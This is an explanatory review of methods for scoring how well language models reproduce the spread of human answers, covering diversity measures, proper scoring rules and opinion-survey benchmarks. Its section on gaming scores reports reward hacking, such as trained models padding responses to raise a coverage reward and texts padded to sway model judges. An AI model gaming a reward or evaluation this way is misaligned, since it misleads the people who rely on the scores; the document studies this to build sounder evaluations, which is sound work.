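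Human answers can also vary without any real disagreement. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that raters disagreed 37% of the time in a widely used dataset of preferences between chatbot replies, and that much of this is thought to be random noise. Suppose 20% of people answer no to one question because they hold a minority view. On another question, everyone's view is yes, but each person answers no by mistake 20% of the time. If yes and no are a distance of 1 apart, the average distance between two people's answers is 0.32 for both questions.

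A kernel score wouldn't solve this problem, because it would treat the mistakes as part of the target. But an evaluator who has human respondents can look for mistakes by asking them again, since people with a settled view would repeat their answers and those who answered by mistake would often change them. The evaluator must then decide which variation to keep. Slocum and colleagues give the example of someone who chooses randomly between two synonyms because they have no preference. A model that always uses the same synonym has still lost some of the variety of human writing.

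### New approaches and new wordings

Mathematics is a useful test of these measures because a problem can have one correct answer and several ways to reach it. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses 80 pairs of correct solutions to 20 problems. The researchers initially labeled half the pairs as using the same approach and half as using different ones. Seventeen annotators judged the pairs independently, two per pair. The two agreed on 80% of the pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

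Both cosine distance and a measure based on pairs of adjacent words sometimes rated two versions of one approach as more different than two separate approaches. One reason is that solutions to the same problem share a lot of text, such as the restated conditions and the format of the answer. The measures were less accurate on problems where this overlap was high. Another is that wording can affect the measured distance more than the approach does. When the researchers made small changes to wording or notation, such as rewriting y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0, solutions with the same approach became farther apart than the original solutions with different approaches.

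Lee and colleagues then used GPT-5.2 to sort a larger collection of correct solutions by approach. It agreed with the human labels on 85% of the 80 pairs. The researchers compared sets of four solutions and checked how often each diversity measure scored the set with more approaches higher. Cosine distance and the other measures did well when one set had a single approach and the other had two, but much worse at telling two approaches from three, or three from four. The pattern was the same with four other embedding models. On individual pairs, cosine distance was the weakest of three measures for all three models that had written the solutions, and simple word overlap was the best for two of those models.

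These errors matter when developers use diversity scores to guide training. Lee and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to solve problems, with a bonus for correct solutions whose wording differed. The model kept its textual diversity, but the average number of approaches in 16 correct solutions fell from 2.3 to 1.6. Training without the bonus gave 1.7, a difference within the variation between training runs. Later in training, textual diversity rose, and 81% of the increase came from greater variation among solutions with the same approach.

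### Do the scores agree with people and with each other?

Embedding diversity looks better when the outputs differ more obviously. Jain and colleagues showed 11 people 105 pairs of GPT-4o responses and asked whether a user would find the two responses in each pair meaningfully different. The table gives each measure's rank correlation with the majority's answer. The classifier comes from NoveltyBench, a benchmark of creative tasks, and the judges are three language models given the task's definition of a meaningful difference.

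| Measure | All tasks | One correct answer | Advice or opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary diversity | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Embedding diversity | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.79 |
| NoveltyBench classifier | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Judges with task definitions | 0.90 to 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Two replies to a factual question can be nearly identical except for the name that answers it, which probably explains the low correlations in the second column. The results for advice and opinions are encouraging, but they come from only 15 pairs. The test may also have been easy, because the researchers produced two thirds of the pairs by prompting GPT-4o for the kind of difference that their definitions describe. Many pairs may therefore have differed more clearly than ordinary repeated outputs do.

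*One Model, Many Modes* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger comparison, without human ratings. It covers 5,809 sets of ten responses, mostly to creative prompts, from three models and five sampling methods. A Gemini model rated the diversity of each set from 1 to 5. Across individual sets, these ratings had a rank correlation of 0.55 with embedding diversity, computed as mean cosine distance, and 0.39 with a measure of word sequences that the responses didn't share. Averaging by model, dataset and sampling method raised the correlations to 0.67 and 0.55. Both measures are therefore more useful for comparing methods over many prompts than for judging one set of outputs.

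The measures disagree because they measure different things, not because of random error. When Chen and colleagues split the prompts into random halves, each measure's averages on one half correlated at about 0.97 with its averages on the other. The choice of embedding model mattered less than the choice of measure. Averages from three embedding models correlated with each other at 0.87 to 0.98, though their agreement with the judge ranged from 0.52 to 0.67.

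The judge is not a reliable standard either. Chen and colleagues had five language models rate the same 95 sets, and all five ratings were within one point of each other for only 39% of the sets. Agreement was weaker for diversity than for quality or novelty. Gemini, the judge in the main comparison, gave average diversity ratings 0.6 to 1.2 points higher than the other four. A low correlation with Gemini could therefore reflect a fault in the embedding, a fault in Gemini or a difference in what the two measure as diversity. Jain and colleagues' judges did much better, but their task was only to detect whether two responses differed in a specified way.

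### When a diversity score is enough

The case for embedding diversity is that it is cheap, needs no human sample and can detect a change in a model. Chen and colleagues computed it at every temperature they tested, but used the Gemini judge at only one because of the expense. Su and colleagues' software can apply 22 measures to anything with an embedding, including recordings of speech. In their tests, the Vendi score was still practical to compute for large collections, while a measure based on the shortest route through all the embeddings took more than an hour for 10,000 items.

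Such scores can track change well. Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 versions of Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, with 16 outputs per prompt. The mean cosine distance fell from 0.32 for the base model to 0.12 for the final reasoning model and 0.11 for the instruction-tuned one. The average Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. The prompts, sampling settings and embedding were the same throughout, so this is good evidence that training made the outputs more alike.

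A fall in embedding diversity doesn't necessarily mean that training removed anything worth keeping, because wrong answers also add to diversity. For six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues repeated the calculation with only the correct outputs. On a test of following instructions, 83% of the fall in diversity remained. The figure was between 57% and 64% on mathematics, 38% on one programming test, and less than 10% on another, where nearly all the lost diversity had come from errors.

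Diversity among correct answers also predicted how much accuracy improved when a model tried each problem several times and its most common answer was used. Two versions of the model each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems, but one version's correct solutions were twice as diverse. With 16 attempts per problem, accuracy rose by 15 percentage points for the more diverse version and 7 for the other. This is only one pair of models, but other models followed the same pattern on the mathematics tasks.

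Using embedding diversity is justified when an evaluator compares versions of a model on the same task, keeps quality fixed, and has a separate reason to want more variety. The embedding must also respond to the kind of variety that matters, which the evaluator can check on texts with known differences.

Questions of opinion rarely meet these conditions. They have no answer key for removing bad outputs, and the right amount of variety depends on how much people disagree. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that their scores can't identify which perspectives a model has lost, and that a model could lose some perspectives and remain diverse.

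For example, suppose people answer the A/B/C question in short paragraphs, and the average cosine distance is 0.10 between paragraphs with the same view and 0.20 between those with different views. A model that matches people in both views and wording has a diversity of 0.146. Another model always argues for A but varies its wording more, so its paragraphs are 0.15 apart on average. The second model has a slightly higher diversity, although it never expresses the views of 30% of people.

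## How can each score be improved without matching the target?

*Gaming* a score means improving it without bringing the model closer to what the score is meant to measure. This can be unintentional. A developer might adjust the temperature until a benchmark result looks good, a training process might reward whatever raises the score, or a model might repeat a memorised answer to a test question that appeared in its training data.

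### The same strategies under different scores

The table shows how four strategies score on the A/B/C question, which people answer in the shares 70/20/10. *Regret* is a model's expected loss minus that of a model that matches the human shares. A parser sorts the replies into A, B, C and a fourth outcome, with a target of zero, for gibberish or replies that list all three answers. For diversity, the distance between two replies is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they differ, and no two gibberish replies are identical. Lower is better for the two regrets and the total variation distance, and higher is better for the other two scores.

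| Model | Brier regret | Log regret (nats) | Total variation distance | Distinct valid answers in 20 replies | Embedding diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human shares | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.87 | 0.46 |
| Always A | 0.14 | infinite | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Even thirds | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 3.00 | 0.67 |
| Human shares, but one reply in five is gibberish | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 2.78 | 0.65 |
| All three answers in every reply | 1.54 | infinite | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0.00 |

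No strategy scores better than matching the human shares on Brier regret, log regret or total variation distance. The sample-based Brier score has the same regret on average. Giving each of the three answers a third of the time beats matching on both of the other scores, and mixing in gibberish raises diversity almost as much. The total variation distances assume that the evaluator knows the exact human shares. If the target were one person's answer instead, always answering A would look best.

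The result for listing depends on how the evaluator reads a reply. If the parser takes the first answer mentioned, a model that always lists A first is scored as if it always answered A, and its Brier regret falls from 1.54 to 0.14. If a grader accepts any reply that mentions the person's answer, the model is counted as agreeing with everyone. Someone who asked for an overview of the debate may want a list, so listing is gaming only when the score is meant to measure how often a model gives each answer.

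Mixing noise into a model lowers its likelihood score only slightly on long texts, as the mixture of 1% good model and 99% noise showed. A score computed from the model's own texts, such as MAUVE, would detect the noise immediately.

A model that only repeats memorised texts produces convincing samples but has a very poor loss on new texts, as Theis and colleagues noted. If the memorised texts are the evaluator's reference sample, the model's coverage and MAUVE will be high too. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that a model makes no errors if it only repeats error-free training text or always says "I don't know", but in both cases it fails to learn the distribution of language.

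On a question with three options, copying is harder to distinguish from success. A model that repeats the stored answers of 100 people has an average Brier regret of only 0.005. It does match the target on that question, but this doesn't show that it can predict opinion on questions whose answers it hasn't stored.

### What a proper score doesn't prevent

Under a proper scoring rule, misreporting a fixed target cannot raise a model's expected score. This guarantee assumes that the model has not seen the human answers, that its developer cares about the average score, and that the evaluator scores the distribution users will get.

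Leaked survey data breaks the first assumption. If a model must predict each respondent's answer from a description of that person and has memorized the survey, it can put all its probability on the right answer each time and get a log loss of 0. When the descriptions carry no information about the answers, an average loss well below the target's entropy would suggest a leak, but for free text the evaluator usually doesn't know the entropy.

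If only the top-ranked developer wins a prize, each developer should maximise their chance of ranking first rather than their expected score. Suppose ten developers all know that 70% of people answer yes to a question, and the best Brier score on one person's answer wins. If all ten report 70%, they tie, and each has a 10% chance of the prize. If one reports 71% instead, that developer wins whenever the person says yes, which is 70% of the time. If the organiser scores them on 1,000 people's answers, a report of 71% still wins about 35% of the time against nine rivals who report 70%. With more data, the exaggeration that gives the best chance of winning gets smaller, but a small exaggeration still wins more often than an honest report.

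Pass marks can have a similar effect. Suppose a model passes a test if its average Brier score on ten people's answers to the A/B/C question is 0.20 or lower. A model with the human shares passes only if all ten people answer A, which happens 3% of the time. The always-A model also passes if one person gives another answer, so it passes 15% of the time, even though its expected score is worse. The pass mark is far below the best possible expected score of 0.46, so passing takes luck, and the always-A model passes more often because its scores vary more.

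A model can also state one distribution and sample from another, as GPT-4o did in the test by Jang and colleagues. If the stated percentages matched the target, a proper score on them would show no regret, even though the samples came from a different distribution. That would mislead anyone who wants to simulate respondents one at a time.

Finally, if the embedding or judge fails to distinguish an opinion from its opposite, a proper score can't penalize a model for replacing one with the other. Training that also rewards popular replies would then reward the model for dropping the less popular opinion.

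### Judges that padding can influence

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, tested how easily people or models could manipulate scores that compare a text with a reference text. They used seven datasets of peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. Some manipulations removed information, for example by deleting every other sentence. Others tried to raise the score without adding information, by rephrasing the text, appending the same empty sentences to every text or turning firm claims into hedged ones. Language models acting as judges agreed best with human ratings, but manipulations of the second kind could raise the scores they gave.

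Scores based on *mutual information* resisted manipulation better. Mutual information measures how much one text reveals about another. Rewriting a text without learning more about the reference can't increase the mutual information between them, so in theory padding can't raise the score. In practice, evaluators have to estimate mutual information. Xu and colleagues show that if the estimate is always within ε of the true value, a manipulation can raise the expected score by at most 2ε. They warn that ε may be large for manipulated texts, which can be unlike any text the estimator was trained on.

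The paper's most robust score splits the reference into separate claims and uses a language model to check whether the text supports each one. It then subtracts the text's support for claims from an unrelated reference. Generic filler tends to support both sets of claims equally, so it doesn't raise the score. However, the test for manipulation is fairly lenient, because a score passes if it shows no statistically significant increase, and one dataset has only 50 texts.

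Mutual information also can't replace a comparison of distributions. On the A/B/C question alone, it is zero for every model, because the model's answer and a random person's answer are independent once the question is fixed. Reversing every verdict wouldn't change a model's mutual information with the reference, because a reader who knew about the reversal could undo it.

### Training a model for coverage

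Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained small models directly for *Overton pluralism*, which means presenting the range of reasonable views in a response, however common each one is. Each training prompt describes a situation and comes with at least five reference viewpoints. The model writes a list of viewpoints followed by a summary. It gets the largest reward for coverage, the share of reference viewpoints that match an item on the list. It gets smaller rewards for correct format and for uniqueness, which falls when items on the list repeat each other.

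The first matching method had a loophole. Several items could count as matches for the same viewpoint, and an item could look similar to many viewpoints just because they shared words with the prompt or used common moral phrases. A revised method masked frequent words from the prompt and allowed each item to match only one viewpoint. On test prompts with five viewpoints, a model trained with these changes scored 54.6, compared with 39.4 without them.

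Models could also raise their reward by writing longer responses. Without the uniqueness reward, responses kept growing after about 20 training steps, which Fu and colleagues describe as reward hacking. Adding the uniqueness reward stabilised their length. The evidence that the extra text was padding is mixed. On prompts with ten viewpoints, removing the uniqueness reward lowered uniqueness from 98% to 90%, so most items were still distinct, and the test score barely changed, from 42.3 to 42.1. The uniqueness reward can also be exploited, because a list with one item gets the maximum score. When the researchers gave uniqueness the same weight as coverage, the test score on prompts with five viewpoints fell from 54.6 to 43.7.

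The coverage reward reached its maximum at 80%, so a model could omit one viewpoint in five without losing reward. It also didn't penalize distinct items that matched no reference viewpoint. In one published example, about playing video games when there is no work to do, a trained model listed ten perspectives, including a right to privacy. The list went through values, then rights, then duties, the three categories in the dataset behind the prompts. The model had probably learned the form of the reference viewpoints as well as their range. A language model wrote most of those viewpoints and people then checked them, so a response that covers them may not include the views people hold.

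Fu and colleagues prompted some models to give several perspectives and trained others to do so, and the table compares the two groups. The first test uses new prompts from the training dataset, and a separate classifier estimates how strongly a response supports the reference viewpoints. The second is an adjusted version of OvertonBench, which uses opinions that people wrote themselves.

| Model | Training dataset, prompted | Training dataset, trained | OvertonBench, prompted | OvertonBench, trained |
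|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 24.1 | 43.9 | 0.295 | 0.342 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27.2 | 46.7 | 0.326 | 0.359 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 21.2 | 45.6 | 0.394 | 0.424 |
| Qwen3 8B | 27.3 | 47.2 | 0.337 | 0.428 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.2 | | 0.441 | |

Training improved every model on both tests, so the models learned something that carries over. But while all four trained models beat GPT-5.4 on the first test, none did on the second, so much of their advantage on the first seems specific to the dataset.

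Fu and colleagues' adjustment to OvertonBench also favours responses that list views. Under the original instructions, a judge model decides whether the whole response would represent a particular person's view. Fu and colleagues had it decide whether the response contained at least one clear perspective matching that view, because the original instructions often favour a response that takes one side. The change suits their aim, and they present it as a different setting, not a replacement for the benchmark. But a response that gives every view a clear paragraph could satisfy everyone under the new instructions, so the scores aren't comparable with the original ones.

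### Longer statements and friendlier raters

In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) used coverage to compare statements written by a language model with press releases from Swiss political parties. Other language models, each given one lawmaker's record, rated how well a text represented that lawmaker. A faction of a party counted as covered if its average rating was at least 3.75 out of 5.

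A longer text can address more factions, so Gudiño-Rosero limited the generated statements to 200 tokens while leaving the press releases at full length. The generated statements still had clearly higher coverage in 47 of 62 comparisons, which their length can't explain. But the language model had revised its statements over five rounds using feedback from the same raters that scored them, and the parties' press officers had no such feedback. When the ratings were based on the lawmakers' speeches instead, the generated statements won 29 of 42 comparisons, so their higher coverage doesn't depend entirely on the original ratings.

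A model can also game the threshold by writing bland statements. A statement that all four factions rate 3.8 has full coverage, while one that three factions rate 5 and the fourth rates 3.7 has a coverage of 0.75. Gudiño-Rosero acknowledges that merging minority concerns into a single voice can raise coverage while hiding disagreements that voters need to see.

### Provably proper scores for a single text

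In *ElicitationGPT*, Wu and Hartline (2024) tried to score free text with the guarantees of a proper scoring rule. They scored students' reviews of each other's homework, using the instructor's review as the truth. A language model extracts a list of points from the instructor's reviews of one assignment, such as whether a proof has a mistake. It then records whether each student's review agrees with each point, disagrees with it or doesn't mention it. A proper scoring rule compares these entries with the instructor's.

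Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules*, set out one such rule, which depends on how common each point is. If 20% of submissions have a certain mistake, the rule gives these losses:

| The review says | Loss if the mistake is there | Loss if it isn't | Expected loss without reading the homework |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a mistake | 0 | 0.625 | 0.50 |
| There is no mistake | 1 | 0.375 | 0.50 |
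| "I don't know" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A student who reads the homework and reports correctly has an expected loss of 0.30, while one who guesses does no better than one who admits ignorance. Wu and Hartline prove that this holds even if the language model makes mistakes and the student tries to exploit them. The language model turns anything a student writes without reading the homework into entries unrelated to that particular submission, and no such entries have a lower expected loss than "I don't know".

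The guarantee is weaker for a student who has read the homework. Wu and Hartline prove that honesty is this student's best strategy if the language model reads every review perfectly, and if students either know the truth about a point or know only how common it is. The second condition excludes students who have some evidence about a point but aren't certain.

A proper score can still reward the wrong things, such as comments on tidiness. Lu and colleagues therefore searched among proper rules for the one closest to the instructor's own grades. That rule's scores correlated with the grades at 0.72, compared with 0.29 for the best unadjusted rule they tested. The data came from 516 reviews in two algorithms courses, or about 23 per assignment, so the result is weak evidence about other kinds of writing.

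These rules score whether one text is true, not how well a model matches a distribution. Suppose half of people usually agree with a point, but 70% agree with it on this question, and an evaluator treats a random person's opinion as the truth. Under the rule above, a model that always agrees has an expected loss of 0.30, while one that agrees 70% of the time has an expected loss of 0.42. Frongillo and colleagues showed that no score that uses a single model answer can be strictly proper for the distribution that answer was drawn from.

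### Right-or-wrong grading

Kalai and colleagues argue that models learn to bluff because of how ordinary benchmarks are scored. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

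"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence target t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability c then has an expected score of c − (1 − c)t/(1 − t), which is above zero only when c is greater than t. At a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing has a positive expected score only when the model is more than 90% sure.

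This discourages bluffing about facts, but it doesn't make a model give each answer as often as people do. If the evaluator grades answers to the A/B/C question against a random person's answer, a model scores best by always answering A when the target is 50% and by always saying "I don't know" when it is 90%. B and C are not the best answer at any target.

### Defences and what they cost

Reporting the validity rate beside coverage exposes gibberish and irrelevant padding. It doesn't expose a model that answers in even thirds, because all its answers are valid and its coverage is higher than the human shares would produce. The evaluator therefore also needs a score that depends on how often each answer appears. If validity is defined as closeness to human writing, the evaluator will also reject some good answers. In the study by Yang and colleagues, about a tenth of people's own answers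 fell outside the validity boundary.

Scoring a model against new human answers protects against leaks. A model that reproduces the shares in a published sample has a total variation distance of 0 from that sample, but on average it is no closer to a new sample than a second group of people would be. A model with the true shares does about equally well on both. A new survey is expensive, though, and opinion may have changed since the old one. An evaluator can avoid the effect of changing opinion by keeping half of the original answers secret, but the published half will then be noisier.

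A fixed output budget limits the gains from long responses and repeated attempts, but it has to count all the output the score could reward. Fu and colleagues report that their trained models wrote 314 to 349 tokens on average, compared with up to 897 for prompted models, but the figures for the trained models count only the summary, not the list of viewpoints before it. A tight limit also favours compressed writing, and may leave no room for the reasons that make a minority view recognisable to the people who hold it.

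An evaluator can check for copying by comparing how close a model's texts are to the reference texts with how close people's texts are to each other. The check may miss paraphrases. Unusual texts are the most informative, because people often write the same short answer independently. A model that draws at random from a large reference sample, producing as many texts as the sample contains, has about a 63% chance of reproducing any given text, however unusual, but a second group of people would rarely write anything like the most unusual ones. In Yang and colleagues' study, the models produced far fewer of the unusual answers than other people did, which is evidence that the models weren't copying the reference sample.

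## What can a score against an opinion survey show?

Pollsters have asked thousands of people the same multiple-choice questions and published the share who gave each answer. An evaluator can use these shares as the target distribution without collecting any human data, and doesn't have to group free-text answers because the options are fixed. Two datasets from 2023 made this a standard test.

### From a poll to a score

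In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues built OpinionQA from 1,498 questions in 15 Pew polls. For each question, they calculated the share of US adults who chose each option, both overall and within 60 groups, such as Democrats or people aged 65 and over. They applied Pew's weights to correct for groups that were over- or under-represented in the sample. They then gave each question to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and recorded the probability that each model assigned to each option letter as its next token.

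Santurkar and colleagues compared the two distributions by dividing the Wasserstein distance between them by its largest possible value and subtracting the result from 1. They chose this distance because most survey options have an order. If every respondent chooses the first option on a four-step scale, a model that always chooses the second scores 0.67 and one that always chooses the last scores 0.

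These scores look high even for poor models. On the A/B/C question, where people divide 70/20/10, a model that always answers A scores 0.80. If people divide 20/40/30/10 over four ordered options, a model that spreads its answers evenly scores 0.90 without using any information about those people. In OpinionQA, OpenAI's base model ada scored 0.82 against political moderates, and text-davinci-003, which was trained on human feedback, scored 0.71. We can't tell from the scores alone whether ada reflected moderate opinion or just spread its answers widely. Comparisons with the agreement between human groups are easier to interpret. On most topics, the models' answers matched the US public's about as well as Democrats' and Republicans' answers match each other on climate change.

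In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the method to other countries. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey. They tested one Anthropic model and scored the similarity between its answers and each country's as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is the square root of the divergence. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

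### Which model distribution is the evaluator scoring?

The original evaluations on OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA used the probabilities a model assigned to the answer options. An evaluator can also ask the model the same question repeatedly and count its answers, or ask it to state what percentage of people would choose each option. Meister and colleagues compared these methods on 100 contentious questions from OpinionQA, 100 from GlobalOpinionQA, and a new dataset in which 346 people read book summaries and rated how likely they were to read each book.

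Each model had to answer as a particular group would. Some prompts only named the group, and others also gave its true answer shares on five similar questions. The table gives the average total variation distance over both kinds of prompt. Assigning every answer option an equal share would give 0.363.

| Model | Option probabilities | Same, after adjusting temperature | 30 answers in one reply | Stated percentages |
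|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.273 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.455 | 0.296 | 0.318 | 0.291 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.469 | 0.328 | 0.244 |
| Claude Opus | | | 0.325 | 0.226 |
| Claude Haiku | | | 0.309 | 0.254 |

GPT-3.5 scores best of the first three models and GPT-4 worst when they are scored on option probabilities. The order reverses when they are scored on the percentages they state. All three do worse than an even guess on option probabilities and better than one on stated percentages.

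Every model described opinions more accurately than it reproduced them in a list of 30 answers. Part of this gap is sampling error, because even 30 draws from the true human distribution would be an average distance of 0.115 from it. If sampling error and the model's own error combine like independent errors, drawing 30 answers at random from GPT-3.5's stated percentages would raise its distance from 0.291 to about 0.31, close to the 0.318 it got. For Claude Opus, the same calculation gives about 0.25, well below the actual 0.325. The evidence for a gap beyond sampling error is therefore strong for Opus and weak for GPT-3.5.

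Meister and colleagues conclude that option probabilities underestimate what models can do, and they recommend other methods. That is right for someone who wants to estimate public opinion. But some simulations make one call per respondent, and the model answers with a single letter at a temperature of 1 without reasoning first. For those simulations, GPT-4's distance of 0.550 is the relevant result. The list of 30 answers in one reply doesn't test this case.

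Even the best stated percentages were only slightly better than human guesses. On the US opinion and book questions, the average distance was 0.204 for GPT-4 and 0.250 for people guessing a group's answers. Meister and colleagues don't find this reassuring, since people are known to be poor judges of what the other party thinks.

### Letters, order and wording

Option probabilities depend on several choices that are rarely reported with the score. The first is how to treat anything the model might write other than an option letter. Santurkar and colleagues ignored other completions and rescaled the letters' probabilities to add up to 1, leaving out any "Refused" option, which they scored separately. Rescaling, like discarding refusals, can give a perfect score to a model that hardly ever answers the question.

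Rescaling can also distort the shares when a letter has more than one token. Many tokenisers have separate tokens for "A" and for "A" after a space. If a model gives 40% to the first, 30% to the second and 30% to "B" without a space, it answers A 70% of the time. An evaluator who counts only the tokens without a space and rescales them to sum to 100% would put A's share at 57%.

A model may also favour a letter or position whatever the option says. *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient* (Lin, 2026) measured this with 11 open models that rated symptoms from interviews. In one version of the answer scale, A meant "not at all" and D meant "nearly every day", and the other version reversed the letters. The share of patients flagged as depressed changed by a median of 21 percentage points between the two versions, and by as much as 85. These were clinical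 ratings by fairly small models, so the effect on opinion surveys could differ in size.

Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with the options in different orders and got similar results. Averaging over orders is sensible, but it can hide the fact that a model's answers don't depend on the question. If a model always picks the first option on a yes-or-no question and the evaluator alternates the order, half its answers will be yes, so its distance from an evenly divided public will be zero.

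The wording of a question also affects a model's answers. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Google's LaMDA gave divergent answers about family depending on whether the prompt used "important", "not important" or "unimportant". Johnson's World Values Benchmark averages over several phrasings of each question and corrects for a model's general preference for certain answer phrases. Averaging makes the result more stable, but a reader also needs to know how much the answers varied between phrasings.

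### SimBench

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, combined 20 datasets of human answers, including OpinionQA, moral dilemmas, gambles and personality tests. They tested 45 models on more than 13,000 combinations of a question and a population. Their score compares a model with an even guess:

S = 100 × (1 − model's distance / average distance of an even guess)

Both distances are total variation distances, and the average covers all the questions in a dataset. A perfect model scores 100 and an even guess averages 0. If the A/B/C question were the only one in the dataset, the always-A model would score 18. On Meister and colleagues' questions, a model that always gave the most popular answer would score about −96.

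Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest score, 40.8, so its distance averaged about 59% of that of an even guess. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 scored about 34.5, most models scored below 20, and ten were below zero. Models did best on attitudes and self-descriptions and worse on choices, such as those between gambles. Even the best models were often worse than an even guess at reproducing how people rate jokes or how far they accept conspiracy theories. More reasoning made little difference. It raised o4-mini's score from 27.8 to 29.0 and lowered Claude's from 40.8 to 39.5.

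Hu and colleagues also compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Instruction tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agree, but lowered it on the most divisive ones. The effect switched from a gain to a loss at about 80% of the maximum possible entropy, and the A/B/C question is at 73%. They attribute this to a trade-off in which instruction tuning helps models follow the task but makes their answers too concentrated.

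The explanation is plausible and fits the overconfidence that Sorensen and colleagues found, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. Hu and colleagues used option probabilities for base models and stated percentages for instruction-tuned ones, because each method suits its kind of model, so the difference in scores reflects both training and method. The formula also favours flat distributions on divisive questions. Because it divides by a dataset's average, a guess spread evenly across the options scores 100 where people are evenly split and far below zero where they agree. A base model that spread its answers widely on every question, whether or not people disagreed, would produce much the same pattern.

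The leading models in SimBench date from the first half of 2025, and evidence about newer ones is mixed. SimBench scores rose with model size, but *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) found that smaller models often did better on its 30 tests. GPT-4.1 Mini scored 61.0, for example, and GPT-4.1 scored 50.4. The GPT-5 models averaged less than three points above the GPT-4.1 models. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) tested eight models on the World Values Survey and found that GPT-5 had the best average, 0.862 on the OpinionQA scale. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tests models as recent as GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, but its main runs set reasoning to minimal to save money.

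The choice of questions can matter more than the choice of model. Morris, Leff and Enns used models to imitate individual respondents in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*. The simulated approval rating for President Trump was within 2.1 percentage points of a real poll, but errors on newer or less prominent questions reached 12.8 points. Morris and colleagues work with a firm that sells surveys of real people, so they have an interest in this result. Still, approval ratings appear in the news every week, so a model may only be repeating a published figure.

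Hu and colleagues think memorisation is unlikely to explain much of their results. Most of their source data is in specialised files that web crawlers can't easily read, and the best models score only about 60 on OpinionQA even though it is widely available. This is a good argument against wholesale copying, but a model could still have learned the approximate result of a well-known poll.

### Accurate totals from inaccurate groups

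A model can match a population's overall answers while misrepresenting everyone in it. The table includes Wu and Bodhwani's example of a model that reverses the answers of two equal groups, and adds two other models with the same total.

| | First group choosing A | Second group choosing A | Everyone choosing A | Distance overall | Distance in each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 20% | 50% | | |
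| Reversed | 20% | 80% | 50% | 0 | 0.6 |
| No difference between groups | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.3 |
| Exaggerated difference | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0 | 0.2 |

The overall error is the average of the groups' signed errors, weighted by group size. Here the reversed model gives A 60 points too little in one group and 60 too much in the other, so the errors cancel. The overall distance can therefore be much smaller than the average group distance, but never larger. This means that a good average group score guarantees a good overall score, but a model with a good overall score can still have large errors within groups.

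Wu and Bodhwani present their case as a mathematical possibility, not an observation. Real models show the milder errors in the last two rows. When Durmus and colleagues asked a model how someone from Russia would answer, its answers became closer to Russian ones on average. But on whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, the model gave 73.9% to "morally unacceptable" and 0.5% to "morally acceptable", while the Russian shares were about 31% and 42.1%. About 31% of Americans also chose "unacceptable", so the model created a difference between the countries that wasn't in the survey data.

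The models in Meister and colleagues' study similarly exaggerated party differences. When they answered as Democrats, the chance of being "very likely" to read a book was 25%, compared with 12% among actual Democrats. Adding real answer shares to the prompt greatly reduced the error. Pew Research Center reports that AI estimates of opinion tend to stereotype groups, represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones and understate disagreement. Stereotyping and understated disagreement often occur together, because a model that gives every member of a group the typical answer makes the group look united and different from others.

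Training can also move errors from one group to another. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, compared three models with 63 groups in the World Values Survey, defined by country, sex, age and education. They trained each model on answers from the five groups it matched worst. For Bielik, a Polish model, the average error fell by 16.8%, and the match improved for all five groups. But its worst errors moved from older Americans to older Chinese people, which a single average would not have shown.

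*Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates a country's opinions by combining a model's answers for many demographic groups. Giving every group equal weight matched the national shares slightly better than weighting groups by their estimated size. If the answers for each group were accurate, the correct population weights would give the best national estimate. Wu and colleagues found that the larger groups had larger errors, so giving those groups less weight helped. The estimated group sizes were also approximate, because the researchers assumed that traits such as religion and education are independent. The better national estimate is therefore not evidence that the model represented the groups better.

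### Errors in the human shares

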